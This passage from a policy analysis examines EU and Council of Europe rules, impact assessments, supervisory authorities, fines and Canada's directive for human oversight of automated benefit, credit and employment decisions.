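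By December, the Commission had apparently moved towards binding rules. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked draft of the Quality Jobs Act would ban dismissals by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other leaked versions would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities, with possible exceptions for purposes such as monitoring fatigue in dangerous jobs. The Commission planned to publish its proposal on 15 December and could still change the text before then.

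The ban on dismissal by algorithm would extend one of the Platform Work Directive's main rules to ordinary employment. It would not by itself protect rejected job applicants or people who apply for loans or benefits.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

An international treaty could also impose duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day, but signing alone does not oblige them to apply the convention. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

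The convention requires states to give affected people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system makes or substantially informs, and an effective way to complain to an authority. This wording would cover the benefits office even if an official signed every refusal. The convention applies only to AI, so it would not cover a simple calculator.

States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, states may either apply its specific duties or take different measures that serve the same purpose. A bank's customers could therefore gain much less than benefit claimants. The convention also creates no court where individuals could bring complaints. The Commission intends to implement it in the EU mainly through the AI Act. Its main value there would be to make it harder for a later legislature to drop these protections altogether.

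### Choosing a legal form

| Form | Whom it can bind | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Providers and deployers in every member state | Act quickly, or rewrite the procedure for purely national benefits |
| National administrative law | Public offices, whatever software they use | Reach banks and private employers, or change product rules that the AI Act has settled |
| Procurement conditions | The supplier that wins the contract | Cover software the office writes itself, or normally give applicants a claim |
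| Collective agreements | Employers and their staff | Protect applicants directly |
| Certified codes | Organisations that choose to join | Bind the organisations that stay out |

An EU regulation is the best way to impose duties on software companies, because a company can then build one product for the whole market. A regulation could also add tests of human overseers to the AI Act. For rights at work, the EU treaties provide for directives with minimum standards, so platform workers must wait for national laws.

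National administrative law is a good place for the rules on hearings, reasons and review. Courts can annul a refusal that breaks these rules, so an applicant gets a remedy without having to prove that the software was defective. A state can also legislate faster than the EU, and could still require its offices to test older systems before 2030.

Starting with its next contract, the benefits office could refuse to buy software unless the supplier provides full logs, accepts planted test files and corrects recurring errors within a fixed period. EU procurement law requires such conditions to relate to the contract, and these clearly do. But a small office has little influence over a large supplier, and an office content with quick approvals has no reason to enforce them. Thirty offices buying together could demand more and share the cost of an inspector.

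Collective agreements can protect time for review and protect staff who override the system. The GDPR expressly allows them to contain more specific rules on employees' data, although in 2024 the Court of Justice held that such agreements must still respect the GDPR's general requirements. However, unions represent the officials, whose interests sometimes differ from those of applicants. Staff may reasonably distrust tests that use planted errors if managers could use the results to discipline them, so an agreement could allow the results to be used only to improve the system and training.

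Certified codes are voluntary, but a company that joins one accepts duties that an outside body can check. Under the GDPR, an accredited body monitors whether members follow an approved code and can suspend those that do not. This monitoring does not apply to public authorities, so it could cover a bank but not a benefits office. The office could instead seek a GDPR certificate, which lasts at most three years. A certificate does not reduce the office's legal responsibility, and an office with poor oversight can choose not to apply.

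### The case against adding anything

The benefits office already has to assess risks to personal data and give reasons for its refusals, and in time it will also have to comply with the AI Act. Another law could add an assessment with similar questions. If that assessment took 40 hours per system, a town with twenty systems would spend 800 hours on it, slightly more than the 789 hours a month that the benefits office needs for its strongest version of human review. If the town has no extra staff and has to take the time from reviews, applicants may lose more from the missing reviews than they gain from the assessments.

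This is more a reason to avoid duplicate documents than to reject new duties. A rule that officials must catch 70% of planted errors would add something that none of the existing documents provides. The gains from consultation may also offset its expense. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from new technology. Three firms are too few to settle the question, and the experiment did not concern welfare benefits.

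Different national rules could also divide the market. If ten countries each required a different oversight screen, a small company might sell in only two of them. This concern is serious for recruitment and credit software, but less so for benefits software, which companies have to adapt to each country's income limits and family rules anyway.

Opponents can also argue that it is too early to legislate. The high-risk rules have not begun to apply, and the standard on oversight could still require tests with known errors, which would close the most important gap without a new law. But the standard will be voluntary, and it can help only with systems that the AI Act covers, so it would not help an applicant who is refused because of a simple calculator's result.

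The political trend in the EU is towards fewer duties. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that, besides postponing the high-risk rules, the 2026 amendments removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate rules on machines. The pending changes to the GDPR may also weaken workers' data rights, according to a trade union institute's study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Drivers have used those rights to find out how Uber's software treated them.

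In this climate, a proposal for a comprehensive new code of AI ethics would probably fail or lose its stricter parts, just as the Parliament's request on algorithmic management lost the word "legislative". A short amendment requiring public bodies to test their overseers has a better chance. It would also be easier to defend on the EU's own terms, because public bodies could use the results to drop checks that don't work.

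## Supervision, impact assessments and sanctions

Tests of officials protect applicants only if somebody outside the benefits office can see the results and act on them. Suppose the office installs its system in January 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk rules have begun to apply. It then faces these checks:

| Step | Who acts | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | The office | Its own procedures and whatever the software company tells it |
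| Conformity assessment | The software company | Design, training data and test results, but not the officials at work |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The office | Who applies, how officials check proposals, how applicants complain |
| Registration | Both | The public sees short entries and summaries |
| Monitoring in use | Both | The office sees logs and appeals; the company sees what the office passes on |
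| Incident report | Usually the company | The incident and its likely cause |
| Inspection | Authorities | Documents, data and sometimes source code |
| Fine or order to stop | Authorities | The evidence from the inspection |

### Before the first refusal

Article 35 GDPR requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with legal effects on the results. The organisation must describe the processing, justify it, and set out the risks and how it will address them. It normally does not share the assessment. It has to consult the data protection authority only if it concludes that a high risk remains, so an organisation that underestimates its risks avoids this outside check.

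The software company assesses its own product. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the AI Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. It must keep the documentation for ten years and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. The office receives the instructions for use but has no general right to the full documentation.

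The office is also responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses high-risk recruitment software is exempt.

The office must state which groups the system could harm, how officials will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* specifies that the last point includes arrangements for complaints. The office then sends the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't have to wait for approval.

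The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). An office that has already assessed its data protection risks can build on that work because the new assessment complements it, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The combined form in DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is still 64 pages long.

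The questions in an impact assessment matter more than its length. An office can simply answer yes to "Do officials oversee the system?", but it has to run a test to answer "How many of the last 100 planted errors did they catch?" Outsiders can also improve the answers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial guide for researchers, includes participation in its method. A claimants' adviser, for example, would probably have mentioned one-off bonuses before the system started misreading payslips.

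Finally, the company registers the system in an EU database, and the office registers its use, with summaries of both impact assessments. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Outsiders also learn from the database when a company has declared its own system exempt from the high-risk rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for exempt systems. Niestadt reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, objected to keeping such classifications purely internal. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, wants authorities to watch closely how companies use the exemption.

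### Once the system is running

The company must collect data on how its system performs, but depends on the office for much of that data. If 12 applicants appeal because of the bonus error and the office corrects their files without telling the company, the company may never learn of the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that Commission guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules begin.

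The company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. An office that discovers one must immediately tell the company and the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It is doubtful whether the bonus error qualifies, because the 40 wrongful refusals primarily break national benefits law. The case would be much stronger if the error mainly affected workers from other EU countries, since EU law forbids discrimination against them. The Commission consulted on guidance about incidents in September 2025 but had not finalised it by the following summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

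Anyone may make a complaint, which can lead to an inspection. Market surveillance authorities can monitor systems remotely and examine documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They may demand source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient. A person who complains under the GDPR can go to court if the authority does not respond within three months. The AI Act has no equivalent guarantee, and authorities only take complaints into account in their work.

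If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most, and can restrict or ban it if the company does not comply. The authority can also order changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. Separately, a data protection authority can forbid the office from using the system to process applicants' data.

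### Who supervises

Three kinds of authority could be involved. The data protection authority enforces the GDPR. A market surveillance authority, a type of body familiar from product safety, enforces the AI Act. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies, can obtain the documents they need for their work. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. They cannot impose fines under the AI Act themselves.

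The financial supervisor usually handles market surveillance for a bank's credit scores. If one corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible.

Member states had to name their authorities and adopt rules on penalties by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine had named both required authorities: a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which supervises outside certifiers. Another twelve had named one or announced plans, and six had named neither. Germany's upper house has since cleared a law that gives the task to the Federal Network Agency, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*.

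The Commission's shorter list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026, three of them provisional (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Sources disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute cites a law that named the Danish authorities in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had no national supervisor. The law is the better evidence, although Denmark was still missing from the Commission's list in April.

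All 27 states have named their fundamental rights bodies. The number of bodies per state ranges from one in Hungary to 20 in Germany, so a German applicant may struggle to find the right one.

The AI Act requires authorities to have adequate staff and money but sets no minimum, so a country can name an authority without giving it inspectors. At EU level, the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit deals with the most capable models and will not inspect the benefits office. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

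### What a breach can cost

| Law | Breach | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No proper impact assessment, and other organisational failures | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| GDPR | Breach of basic principles, Article 22 or the right to information | €20 million or 4% |
| AI Act | A banned practice | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act | Breach of most duties of providers and deployers, including oversight | €15 million or 3% |
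| AI Act | False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower of the two. If the software company is small and has a turnover of 40 million euros, its maximum fine for breaching the oversight rules is 1.2 million euros.

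The AI Act's list of breaches leaves out Article 27, which requires fundamental rights impact assessments. Any fine for skipping an assessment therefore depends on national law, and a state that has not provided for such a fine may be unable to impose one.

Both laws also let each member state decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. Germany's federal data protection act rules this out, Ireland generally caps such fines at one million euros, and the Dutch authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million. The AI Act caps fines on EU institutions at 1.5 million euros for banned practices and 750,000 for other breaches. A German benefits office might therefore escape a fine for conduct that would cost a bank millions, though authorities can still order the office to stop.

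### Fines so far

The AI Act's oversight duties have not begun to apply, so the relevant fines come from data protection law. The clearest case about human oversight dates from November 2024, when Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the delivery company Glovo's Italian subsidiary, five million euros over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders.

Foodinho's software scored riders, gave those with high scores first choice of shifts, assigned orders and blocked accounts. Riders had no proper way to have a person intervene or to contest the result. The authority had opened its investigation after a young rider died in a road accident in Florence and the company's system sent a message deactivating his account. The fine, about 143 euros per rider, also covered facial recognition and location tracking, so it doesn't show how large the penalty for the missing oversight alone would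 have been.

In September 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for failing to give customers adequate reasons for automated decisions. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several people with good credit ratings and did not properly explain why when they asked. The authority had reduced the fine because the company cooperated. In 2023, the Berlin authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for much the same failure.

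In 2026, enforcement of the AI Act focused on AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including their number and their effects on the EU. The request did not concern decisions about applicants.

Foodinho gave people no proper way to reach a human, which an inspector can establish from its procedures. None of these authorities fined an organisation because its staff checked decisions but missed the errors. Such a fine would have depended on measurements of how often staff missed errors, which nobody was required to make.

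### Whether higher fines improve oversight

A fine deters an organisation only if it expects to get caught. The stronger form of review costs the benefits office 27,560 euros a month more than the three-minute check, or about 331,000 a year. If weak oversight carries a 2% chance of a fine each year, a fine of one million euros costs the office an average of 20,000 euros a year, and a manager who considered only money would keep the three-minute check. The fine would have to exceed 16.5 million euros to make the stronger review cheaper, which is above the AI Act's ceiling of 15 million. A fine of one million would be enough if the chance of detection rose to a third.

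Managers also care about their reputation and obeying the law, so deterrence is probably stronger than this calculation suggests. But the calculation still supports more inspections rather than higher maximum fines.

Higher fines can also lead an office to improve its documents instead of its human oversight, because better documents are the easiest way to avoid a fine if the authority examines nothing else. For example, the office can record that every official completed a course on automation bias but leave the caseload unchanged.

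If the authority punishes individual wrongful refusals, officials have a reason to overturn a proposed refusal whenever they are in doubt. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and officials catch 80 of them while overturning 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that fear of a fine leads them to catch 90 but overturn 20% of the correct ones. Ten more families are then spared a wrongful refusal, and 285 more people receive money they aren't entitled to. At 900 euros each, this costs 256,500 euros a month, or 25,650 euros for each additional family spared.

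Medicine offers some evidence of such defensive behaviour. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly American heart patients. Where states had directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had evidently protected doctors more than patients. Benefits officials don't face malpractice suits, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

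The sanction should therefore depend on conduct that the office controls and an inspector can verify. An office that refuses to test its officials, falsifies the results or ignores a failed test should face a heavy fine. An office that tests honestly but gets poor results should be ordered to improve or stop, because fining it for those results would encourage it to choose easier tests.

### A formal model of penalties

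In a mathematical model from September 2026, Bauer proposes a different way to make human oversight credible. The "penalty" in the model is a sum that a company promises its client by contract, not a regulator's fine, and the "ceiling" is the largest such sum that courts will enforce.

Suppose a consultancy uses AI to assess files for the benefits office and says its experts can take over when the AI fails. The office cannot see whether those experts exist or have kept their skills. A promise to pay for failures can persuade it, because a consultancy without capable staff would have to pay too often. The payment has to satisfy three conditions:

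1. It must compensate the client on average, although the client cannot prove every failure.
2. The company must have the capital or insurance to pay it.
3. A court must be willing to enforce it.

If a failure would cost the office 100,000 euros and the office could prove 85% of failures, the promised sum must be at least 100,000/0.85, or about 118,000 euros. An AI that checks the work tends to miss the same errors as the AI that produced it if both are built on the same model. If this reduces the share of failures the office can prove to 51%, the promised sum must rise to about 196,000 euros.

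The third condition makes enforcement depend on expectations of enforcement. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts have enforced a contractual penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would count maintaining human expertise as such an interest, but only where the promised payments could sustain it. Whether they could depends on how much people expect courts to enforce.

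In the calibration for England, courts enforce four times the loss where they recognise the interest and only the loss elsewhere. If people expect twice the loss, promises work in about 46% of cases. Courts then enforce an average of 2.38 times the loss (0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 1). This is more than people expected, so expectations rise, eventually to four times the loss. If expectations start below the tipping point of 1.77 times the loss, they fall until courts enforce only the loss. At that level no promise can work, because proof is never certain.

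A temporary shock can therefore do permanent damage. In one simulation, insurers withdraw cover for AI errors, so companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss. The market recovers if cover returns after one period, but after three, expectations have passed the tipping point and continue to fall even with full insurance.

A proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics, so the doubts concern the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human expertise as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling that it is not one would remove the mechanism. The fourfold multiple comes from litigation over default interest on a loan. Other calibrations put the tipping point between about 1.6 and 2.2. Companies can also write the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, which courts do not review as a penalty.

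A legislator cannot use the model to decide how high a fine should be, because a statute sets the maximum and the applicants who suffer from bad oversight are not parties to the contract. The model's most useful lesson for public law is that better logs raise the share of failures that someone can prove, which makes a penalty of any given size more effective.

### Self-assessment or outside certification

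A software company knows its own system better than an outside assessor does, and an internal assessment is quick and fairly cheap. Niestadt reports that the Commission originally estimated a company's maximum compliance costs at 10,000 euros but later conceded that several of its estimates might be too low. However, a company that assesses its own system loses a sale if it finds that the system doesn't pass.

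An outside certifier is more independent, but not fully independent. The company usually chooses and pays the certifier, and one known to be strict may lose clients. Its checks can also be narrow. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

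Certification would not fix the weakness in oversight unless the certifier looked for different evidence. None of the oversight checks listed by Buscemi and colleagues tests whether people catch errors, so an outsider who used them would reach the same answer as the company, at a higher price. Whether the company or an outsider does the assessment, it also happens before the office has assigned any officials.

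Under the ethics certificate that the Parliament proposed in 2020, a public authority would have assessed every high-risk system. If a country has 200 such systems and each assessment takes 400 hours, the total is 80,000 hours a year, which would require more than fifty inspectors. Inspecting 20 systems chosen at random each year would require five or six. Companies could assess their own designs, knowing that one system in ten would be inspected each year by someone the authority chose and the companies jointly paid. Systems that refuse essential benefits should be inspected more often, and inspectors should also visit the offices that use them.

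### Canada's graded system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links human involvement directly to the impact assessment. It has applied to federal institutions since 2019, and the government last revised it in June 2025. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a simple calculator falls under the same rules as a neural network.

Before using a system, an institution fills in a public questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which places the system on one of four levels:

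| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

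Other duties increase with the level. From Level II up, the institution must have experts review the system and must publish a summary of their review. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The institution must publish its completed questionnaire, whereas an EU office only has to publish summaries.

The institution scores its own system, however, and precautions can lower the score. If the institution earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A benefits system with a raw score of 52% would drop to about 44%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Some precautions reduce harm, but others mainly show that the institution has consulted people and written documents.

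The directive is an internal government policy, so a breach leads to management measures rather than a fine from an independent authority. It also sets no minimum for how many errors the person at Levels III and IV must catch.
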